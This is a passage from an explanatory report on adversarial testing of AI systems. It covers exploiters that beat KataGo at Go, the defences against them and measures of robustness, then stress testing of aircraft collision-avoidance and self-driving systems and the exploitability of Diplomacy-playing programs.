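The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass as long as passing might still affect the result. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second exploiter with a completely different strategy. This exploiter gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the exploiter's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until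 one move before the capture.

This cyclic exploiter won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program searching 4,096 positions per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With 50 games, the margin of error on the 72% figure is about 12 percentage points.

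The exploiter searched only 600 positions per move and used a crude model of KataGo. It took KataGo's replies straight from the network, as if KataGo did not search. Fully simulating KataGo's search would have taken thousands of times as much computation. The shortcut matters more for some weaknesses than for others. The passing exploiter won only 15% of games with the shortcut against KataGo searching eight positions per move, but 88% when it simulated KataGo's search.

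An exploiter trained against KataGo should do badly against other programs, and this one won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

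### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing rings. Most of the same research team tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

After KataGo trained against known attacks, it no longer lost to the original cyclic exploiter. Tseng and colleagues then trained that exploiter further against the defended program, using 8% of the computing that the defence had used, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also trained an early version of the exploiter that didn't yet use rings, and this exposed a new weakness. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, in a position where the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position.

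In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the improved KataGo. At moderate levels of search, each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had practised against. However, a newly trained exploiter that had never met the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Training this exploiter took less than 5% of the compute used to train that version of KataGo. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the new exploiter won only 4% of games, while the last exploiter from the nine rounds won 59%.

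KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to detect that a long chain of stones forms a ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with a lot of search, and it won two of three games against professionals. After further training, the cyclic exploiter beat the transformer program in 78% of games.

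The table gives the main results. The training cost of each exploiter includes the cost of any earlier exploiter it started from.

| System under test | Positions searched per move | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's training (GPU-days) | Share of system's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (two-stone gift) | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
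| KataGo, December 2023 (ring) | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the 2022 exploiter at 14% of KataGo's training, based on a lower estimate of the total.)

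The defences made attacks harder but also weakened KataGo. The version that went through nine rounds lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 version at 4,096 positions per move. The transformer result is the least surprising of the three in terms of computing, because the exploiter had used more than four times as much as the program it beat. However, most of that went into earlier training against KataGo, and the further training took only about 410 GPU-days.

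Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness, and conclude that the convolutional network does not. A program that mostly plays copies of itself is unlikely to learn to build or attack rings if none of the copies do.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) offers some contrary evidence. Its hybrid network, which mixes transformer and convolutional layers, reduced the success probability of the cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. But this was measured on 24 existing games, and KataGo's defences also seemed to work against existing attacks until someone trained a new exploiter.

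Since these tests, KataGo has gained transformer networks that play much better than its older ones, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The win rates in the table therefore do not apply to the current program. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's interview with KataGo's developer, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

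### Is KataGo incompetent at Go?

The cyclic exploiter is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. One could argue from this that KataGo isn't competent either:

1. The exploiter beat KataGo under the rules of Go.
2. It won because of a fault in KataGo, and not by being the better Go player.
3. A competent player would not have lost those games.
4. A player who loses games that no competent player would lose is not competent at Go.

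The dispute about scoring concerns the passing attack, which relies on the same gap between computer and human scoring as Timbers and colleagues' Go exploiter. Before counting, people remove dead stones, which are stones that could not escape capture. The computer scoring in these tests, a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, removes them only when an algorithm can prove they are dead. The attacker's stray stones therefore stayed on the board, and KataGo did not get the surrounding points. KataGo would have won under human rules.

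Some people suggested that KataGo had passed early because it was playing in the human style. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all its settings for human play, and that it had trained under these scoring rules at least as often as under any others. Wu estimated that games under these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or up to 20% counting rule sets with only small differences. KataGo lost under rules it had trained for, but this has little bearing on how well it plays against people.

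The ring attack does not depend on the scoring, because the exploiter captures the stones, and people have won with it under ordinary conditions on a Go server. The two-stone gift depends on the superko rule, and many rule sets handle repeated positions differently. But KataGo's network receives a marker for moves that superko forbids, and Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would gain nothing even without that rule.

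A stronger Go program could beat KataGo without revealing any special weakness in it. Wang and colleagues rule this out by looking for a cycle of results: the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter. If the exploiter were better at Go than KataGo, it would beat the amateurs too.

Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if it never fails where an ordinarily skilled person would have succeeded. In their test, an imagined observer who knows how the game will go can ask a person to take over for a few moves. The system is not human-robust if that person, without being told what is coming, would reliably and deliberately turn the loss into a win. KataGo fails this test because an amateur would almost always capture the small group inside the ring in time. It would also fail a less strict test without the observer, since amateurs beat the exploiter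 when they play the whole game themselves.

**The meaning of competence.** People mainly disagree about the last premise. KataGo's average strength isn't in doubt. It beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and later versions of KataGo are much stronger. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attacks, says his group now uses the phrase "typically superhuman". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues for the stricter view because strong human players can beat the strongest programs.

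The two sides agree about what happened in the games but test different claims about KataGo's competence. The attacks don't disprove the claim that it wins against strong players who have not studied its faults, but they do disprove the claim that it can't lose to a weak player. Someone who wants a program to analyse professional games needs only the first claim to be true, while someone who takes bets on KataGo's games against all comers needs the second.

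It also matters that KataGo's weights were fixed during testing, so it could keep losing the same way. A professional who lost a large ring of stones like this would watch for it in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the system while the attacker is still learning.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* also asks whether KataGo has just "one or two bugs" or "a huge field of miscalibrations". The later experiments gave mixed evidence. Most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring, which suggests that KataGo learned one concept badly. But KataGo had to learn to resist each variant separately, even though human players see little difference between them. The two-stone gift was also a separate fault.

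### Measuring how hard a weakness is to exploit

KataGo loses 97% of its games to the cyclic exploiter, so its exploitability is almost as high as that of a program that always resigns. To address this, Timbers and colleagues proposed also measuring how much training an exploiter needs.

Tseng and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take a system π with a fixed amount of computing per move. Its training-compute robustness at level p is

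C(π, p) = the least training that produces an exploiter which wins at least a share 1 − p of its games

where the exploiter may use no more computing per move than the system. For a program that resigns at once, C is zero. For the KataGo of May 2024, searching 65,536 positions per move, the table shows that C at p = 0.5 is at most 3,671 GPU-days, because an exploiter with that much training won 56% of games.

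A successful exploiter sets only an upper limit on C, since an untried attack may need fewer resources. C at p = 0.5 can never exceed the resources needed to train the system, because a second copy would win half the games. If the tester can copy the weights, C falls to zero and stops being informative, so the measure needs to state the tester's level of access.

The compute needed to train an exploiter depends heavily on how much its target searches. Training one to beat the 2022 KataGo playing without search took 20 GPU-days. Training one that could beat it when it searched 4,096 positions per move took 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as much.

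Whether KataGo became harder to exploit over time depends on how the exploiter's training is measured. Between June 2022 and May 2024, the training used for the best ring exploiter in the table rose from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days, and the exploiter's win rate at 4,096 positions fell from 97% to 75%. As a share of KataGo's own training, however, the exploiter's training fell slightly, from 10% to 9%, because KataGo had kept training. GPU-days are the better unit for someone worried about attackers with a limited budget. The share is more useful for judging whether further training makes a system robust, and here it gives little sign of that.

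Neither unit measures how much easier an attack is to learn after it is published. Finding the first ring attack took thousands of GPU-days, but an expert could then learn it by reading game records.

### Liar's Poker and games with more than two players

Learned exploiters can also take little compute to train when the game is small. *Beyond Reasoning* used them on Solly, the Liar's Poker program whose exploiters won less and less as it trained. In the version tested, each player holds three digits, each from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s", and each bid must be higher than the last. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can raise it once or have all hands shown. The bidder then wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right, and pays each opponent one unit if it was wrong.

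*Beyond Reasoning* trained each exploiter, a small network that used no search, for a million moves against a frozen version of Solly. The exploiter learns only from the results of play, so it does not need Solly's move probabilities. The paper trained a separate exploiter for each seat and found no real difference between seats. Networks with layers four times as large won no more, which makes it less likely that the exploiter was too small to find anything better.

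In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against its exploiter and 48% of 100 hands against elite human players. The exploiter appears to have found more weaknesses in Solly's play than the experts did, but the standard error on 100 hands is about five percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A loss is harder to interpret with three players, because two opponents can unintentionally hurt the third. Even perfect play doesn't guarantee against losses in such games. When Solly played two copies of OpenAI's o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The copies bid so predictably that one could infer the other's digits from its bids. The result depends on the seating order, so it is weak evidence of how well Solly plays.

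In games where both players must cooperate to succeed, an exploiter rewarded for the system's failure can simply refuse to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this in a game about collecting coins. The ordinary exploiter learned to collect none, and every system tested against it, good or bad, scored zero. The paper's alternative restricts exploiters to behaviour that would be rational for some player, and these exploiters did reveal differences between systems.

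A tester can also search for bad starting positions without training an exploiter. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, does this for TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 zones, starts play with the ball in one of them, and compares TiZero's result with that of a reference program from the same start. It keeps the situations in which TiZero does worst relative to the reference program, varies them slightly and tries again. This produces a map of where on the pitch TiZero plays badly, and also finds situations in which it mishandles the offside rule. The reference program did better from the same positions, so these failures show weaknesses in TiZero.

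## Opponents in simulators: aircraft and road traffic

Aircraft and road traffic allow only an approximate opponent under the six-question check, because a simulator only approximates how vehicles move and how people drive. The opponent controls the surroundings of the system under test and introduces disturbances, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or an error in a sensor reading.

### Three tasks for the opponent

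Write x for a whole sequence of disturbances and p(x) for how likely it is in normal operation. In their survey, Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x that leads to a failure.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all the x that lead to a failure, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: find the total probability of all the x that lead to a failure.

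Falsification alone often gives useless results. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane too late for you to avoid it, so every car can fail this way. Searching for the most likely failure finds crashes more relevant to normal traffic, but it doesn't show how often they would happen, which matters most in deciding whether to certify the system.

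The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers these tasks along with formal methods, which can prove that some systems never reach a dangerous state. A 2025 talk at JuliaCon, a programming conference, applied the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course, where errors in the controller's observations can cause them to collide.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

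Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Let xₜ be the disturbance at time t and sₜ the state of the simulation at that time. The method looks for the disturbances that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in a failure

To guide the search, Lee and colleagues use a reward with three parts:

- log p(x | s) at every step before the end
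- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. The bonus for failure has to be large, or an ordinary, uneventful flight would score higher.

The opponent then works as follows:

1. It resets the simulator to a fixed starting situation.
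2. At each time step it picks a seed, a number that determines what the simulator's random number generator produces. The generator turns the seed into a disturbance.
3. The simulator lets the system under test react, moves everything forward one step, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. At the end of the run, the opponent adds up the rewards and updates its estimate of how well each seed works at each point.
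5. In the next run it favours seeds with good results, but it also tries some that it has hardly used.
6. After a set number of runs, it reports the sequence with the highest total.

The same seeds always produce the same run, so the opponent can return to any earlier moment by replaying them. The opponent therefore needs no access to the internals of the system or the simulator. The tester only has to run the system and set the seeds.

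A small example shows which sequences the method favors. Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration is normally distributed around zero at each of four time steps, so the likelihood of a deviation of z standard deviations is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Two sequences both end in a collision. In the first, the pedestrian deviates by one standard deviation at every step. In the second, the pedestrian deviates by three standard deviations at one step and walks exactly as expected at the other three.

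- Four small deviations: e^(−(1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135
- One large deviation: e^(−9/2) = e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011

The four small deviations are about 12 times (e^2.5) as likely as the one large shock, so the method returns them. Squaring the deviations penalizes a large shock heavily, so the search tends to find several mild disturbances that coincide.

### Near-collisions in an aircraft warning system

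Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. Both systems detect nearby aircraft and, 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with its internal state hidden.

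The starting positions came from an encounter model, which Lincoln Laboratory had built statistically from radar data covering the whole US airspace. It also gave the likelihood of each manoeuvre. Simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, reacting to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The opponent controlled how they flew when no instruction was active, and still controlled their turns and speed when one was.

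The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each. In 18 of them, the opponent produced a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

Several near-collisions depended on the pilots' delay in reacting. In one, the system issued an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot briefly flew against the instruction before obeying it, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another that was about to pass. Few near-collisions had a single cause, as one would expect from a search that favours several mild disturbances occurring together.

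With three aircraft, the opponent succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. The aircraft started on a circle and all headed for its centre, so their starting positions did not come from radar data. The most useful result was a coordination failure. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs to settle which climbs and which descends, but in some encounters all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave them all the same climb rate, so none gained any vertical separation. Without being told where to look, the opponent had found a problem that the ACAS X developers already knew about and were working on.

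Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the opponent when one system failed and the other did not. This helps show whether a competent system would have avoided the collision. The opponent searched 2,700 starting positions for each system, and found 10 from which only ACAS X failed and 22 from which only TCAS failed. ACAS X tends to warn later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its own advice just as the aircraft crossed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because once the two systems give different advice, the same seed can produce different disturbances.

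### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The opponent controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the opponent found collisions that resulted from this flaw. The researchers already knew about it, so the result mainly shows that the opponent works.

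Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) describe a similar test with two cars and two pedestrians in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They searched for 25 failures and found the same one every time. The leading car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then came too close to it. The car could not have prevented this, so the failures were not evidence that it drives unsafely.

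To get more variety, the researchers changed the reward so that a new failure earned more if its path differed from those already found. The difference between two paths is the average distance between matching points on them. With the same number of search runs, the opponent again returned 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
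| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

In a separate experiment, they used expert rules about blame. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of driving rules under which no collisions would occur if everyone obeyed them. One rule defines the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

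Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is how hard it must then brake, and B is how hard the front car can brake. If the distance becomes unsafe and a driver does not respond as the rules require, that driver is responsible for any resulting crash.

The new reward counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the time. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision under the original reward, but it had behaved improperly in every collision under the new one, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

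The safe distance depends on the numbers used in the rules, so a tester who chooses the wrong response time may blame the wrong party. If a car travels at 12.5 metres per second behind one at 11.1, and both can brake at 6.9 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 2.4 metres with a response time of zero, which Corso, Du and colleagues used because their simulated car reacts instantly. With a response time of one second and an acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared, it is about 17 metres.

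Both driving studies also replaced the log-likelihood in the reward with a simpler penalty, and this can change which failure scores highest. For a single disturbance that deviates by z standard deviations, Koren and colleagues subtract log(1 + |z|), and Corso, Du and colleagues subtract |z|. In the pedestrian example above, the first penalty totals 2.77 for the four small deviations and 1.39 for the one large deviation. The second totals 4 and 3. The large deviation therefore gets the higher reward under both penalties, even though it is 12 times less likely. Anyone who wants the most likely failure should check the reward on a small example like this one.

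### Why a clean record gives only 3/n

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that n independent random trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

*Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) gives the example of 30 trials with no failures, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/30, or 10%. The true rate may be far lower, but 30 trials are too few to show that.

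This makes road testing extremely slow. RAND, a US research institute, studied how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This rate matches 3/n, where n is 275 million miles. The figure also assumes that the software doesn't change during those miles.

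The rule applies only to trials drawn at random from normal operation. If an opponent searches 300 encounters and finds no collision, the failure rate may still be above 1%, because the opponent chose the encounters and may have searched badly. A system that succeeds in hard situations may also still fail in easier ones. The opposite assumption is common in hardware testing, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that it generally fails for automated driving.

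### Why failures need weights

How often an opponent finds failures does not show how often they would occur in normal use. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, had a near-collision in 18% of the encounters that Lee and colleagues searched. A later prototype had one in 0.017% of almost six million random encounters from the same encounter model. Most of this thousandfold difference comes from the search.

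A tester can recover the true rate by weighting each failure, a method called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a sequence of disturbances in normal operation and q(x) its probability when the opponent is choosing. The estimated failure rate after n tests is

(1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the tests that ended in failure

For example, suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the system crashes in a tenth of these cases and never otherwise. An opponent that cuts in on half of all test trips causes a crash in 5% of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 0.05 · 0.0002, or one crash in 100,000 trips, which is the true rate.

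Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that accelerated tests can give misleading probabilities. The weights correct this only if the opponent sometimes tries each kind of disturbance that can cause a failure. If it never brakes suddenly in front of the car, the estimate omits crashes from sudden braking. If it does so a thousand times less often than real drivers, one such crash has a weight of 1,000 and dominates the estimate. A tutorial from Sandia National Laboratories calls this problem weight degeneracy.

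### Trained background vehicles

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built an opponent for estimating crash rates. They simulated natural traffic from large sets of driving data. They then trained a neural network to decide when the most dangerous nearby vehicle should make a hostile manoeuvre, and with what probability. The other vehicles continued to drive naturally.

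Such training normally fails because almost nothing that happens on a road is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every moment without danger from the training data and joined the remaining moments together. In a preliminary experiment, where the network's only task was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned nothing.

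On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs against the trained vehicles and in about one in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic. A crash in the test therefore counted, on average, as one twenty-thousandth of a crash in natural traffic. After this weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test.

The claimed speed-up is the ratio between the numbers of tests that each method needs for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% of the estimate. Random testing of an event with a small probability p needs about

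(1.645/0.3)² / p ≈ 30/p

tests, enough to see about 30 crashes. At one crash in 6.3 million runs, that is 190 million runs.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with trained vehicles | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
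| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The speed-up does not account for training the background vehicles. This matters less if the same vehicles can be used to test several cars, and they did work for a second driving program without further training. The track results also rest on few crashes. The formula implies about 25 in 156 tests if all crashes had equal weight. The confidence interval is based on the crashes that occurred, so it does not account for rare types of crash that the tests never produced.

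Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with their simulation of natural traffic. If real drivers brake late more often than simulated ones, both methods will give the same wrong rate. The study covered only road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not conditions such as weather.

### Making hostile traffic realistic

Since then, much of the research has been about how simulated road users behave. A survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, reports that popular simulators move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trips. A replayed car cannot react, so if the system under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it when a real driver would have slowed down.

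An opponent that can move the other vehicles freely may make them drive unrealistically. When Feng and colleagues trained vehicles purely to cause crashes, three of them learned to surround the tested car, which human drivers would hardly ever do. According to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), an opponent that aims only to create danger behaves unrealistically, but strictly requiring realism can make it less effective.

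Newer methods mostly learn the limits from data. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the opponent to moves that are likely under a model of human driving. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on simulated and real traffic to turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones. Such limits make each failure more believable, but they also exclude very strange driving, some of which a car on a public road will eventually encounter.

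*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system. The method found failures that random simulation had missed. A second method, which trains a generative model to produce failures, needed more computation but found more likely and more varied failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ships.

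### Telling a real weakness from a simulator error

Replay is the easiest check. By using the same seeds, the tester can reproduce a failure exactly, examine each step, and see whether the failure disappears when one disturbance is removed or another system takes over. This can reveal the cause, but if the simulator's physics are wrong, replay will produce the same wrong result every time.

To keep the runs plausible, the tester can discard those in which a vehicle turns or accelerates faster than it physically could, then ask experts about the rest. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden vertical manoeuvres in their study to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the effect of the traffic warnings that ACAS X gives pilots before any instruction. In another case, they could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. The likelihood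 that the search reports, 5.3 · 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision, is a probability density, which can be used to rank similar runs but does not give the chance of a collision.

Testing in a simulator can also miss weaknesses. The simulated aircraft had perfect sensors, and their pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. The opponent therefore could not have found a fault that appears only with noisy readings or a disobedient pilot.

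Comparing simulations with recorded events can expose both kinds of error. A tester can check whether simulated vehicles turn, brake and leave gaps as often as recorded ones do, and whether a failure resembles any known accident. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that testers usually choose what the search may vary without consulting crash records, and builds its tests from such records instead. But records cover only situations that arose, so they don't show how a driver would have responded if the automated car had acted differently, a gap that also affects simulated conversation partners.

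Track tests replace the simulated car and road with real ones. Feng and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The car responded to virtual vehicles that a computer added to its view of the road. This tests the car's actual brakes, steering and computing delays without risking a real collision. The other drivers are still simulated, so the method does not test whether their behavior is realistic.

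Track time is expensive, so testers have to decide which simulated failures to try on the track. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that failures in simulators often do not carry over to the real system, and uses a small number of real tests to correct the simulator's predictions. The simplest correction of this kind subtracts the simulator's average error on the repeated tests from its overall failure rate. Suppose a system fails in 8% of 10,000 simulated scenarios, and the tester repeats 50 randomly chosen ones in reality. If 6 of the 50 fail in the simulator and 4 in reality, the simulator overstates the failure rate by 4 percentage points on that sample, and the corrected estimate is 4%. The paper's method makes similar corrections separately for different regions of the scenario space, and uses them to choose the next real test.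 In driving and robotics tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods of choosing tests.

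## Opponents that stand in for people

A simulated driver only has to move plausibly, but a simulated negotiator or customer also has to react to words, and nobody has a computable account of how people do that. People play the board game Diplomacy both with and without talking, so comparing the two versions shows how much difference language makes.

### Diplomacy without talk

In Diplomacy, seven players each command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so a unit usually needs another unit's support to push into a defended province. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, so players depend on allies even though only one can win.

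In the version of Diplomacy without talk, players communicate only through their orders. The rules leave nothing to chance, so a program can compute the exact result of any set of orders, but it cannot search every possible set. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, estimate that the players can combine their orders in 10^21 to 10^64 ways on a single turn.

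To measure how exploitable a program is, they let six copies of it play six of the countries while an exploiter plays the seventh. An exploiter no better than the copies would win a seventh of the time, or 14.3%. On each turn it does the following:

1. It draws one, two or four samples of the orders that the six copies might give, using their own move probabilities.
2. It draws 256 candidate sets of orders for itself.
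3. It applies the rules to each combination of a candidate and a sample, and a neural network estimates its final score from the resulting position.
4. It plays the candidate with the highest average.

Anthony and colleagues call one version "few-shot" because it responds to only a few samples of the program's play and takes its candidates and judgement of positions from other networks. A stronger version also uses the tested program's own candidates and judgement. The table gives each exploiter's winnings in percentage points above the equal share of 14.3%. The first program learned to beat the latest version of itself, and the other two learned in different ways to beat a mixture of all their earlier versions.

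| Program under test | Few-shot, 1 sample | Few-shot, 4 samples | Stronger, 1 sample | Stronger, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 0.8 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 34.1 |
| Mixture, first variant | 10.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| Mixture, second variant | 2.1 | 14.0 | 22.3 | 41.1 |

Every figure is a lower bound on exploitability. In their main results, Anthony and colleagues report a win rate of 48% for the strongest exploiters, although the largest figure in the table corresponds to about 55%.

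The program in the last row did best in direct play, yet it lost the most to the stronger exploiter. This doesn't prove that it has the worst weaknesses, because the stronger exploiter uses the program's own evaluation of positions, and a more accurate evaluation also makes the exploiter stronger. The few-shot exploiter uses the same outside evaluation against every program, so its results are easier to compare.

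A low few-shot figure does not prove skill either. Anthony and colleagues point out that six copies could all play orders fixed in advance and unite against any player who deviates. They would be hard to exploit but not necessarily good at Diplomacy.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, used both a trained exploiter and human experts. Their program, SearchBot, starts from a network that imitates human players and improves on it by searching one turn ahead. It usually needs at least a minute per turn, so training an exploiter against it would have taken too much computation. They instead trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot, then trained an exploiter against six copies of this clone. The exploiter scored at least 42%. Because the clone plays worse than SearchBot, this result is a lower bound only on the clone's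 exploitability.

The top two players at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention then played 35 games against six copies of SearchBot and averaged only 5.7%. The paper's abstract calls SearchBot "unexploitable by expert humans", but the experts may have missed weaknesses in it. Against the imitation network without search, they scored 22.5% while a trained exploiter scored at least 54%, so they had missed much of what an exploiter could find in that network.

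### Diplomacy with talk

In the full game, players talk privately before each turn, and their promises are not binding. The rules still determine what orders do, but not how a message will change another player's orders.

Even when Diplomacy is played without talking, players attach meanings to moves that are not in the rules. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a game against Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for this version. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It still finished in an extremely strong position. Such departures from custom do not always work. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that a program trained only against itself was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, because it had not learned what human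 allies expect.

Their own program, Cicero, plays the full game. It learned from records of human play, including 40,408 games with almost 13 million messages. To predict another player's orders, it starts with what a person would probably do given the board and the conversation, then shifts the prediction towards orders that would benefit that player. At each step of the calculation, the probability of a set of orders a is proportional to

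τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

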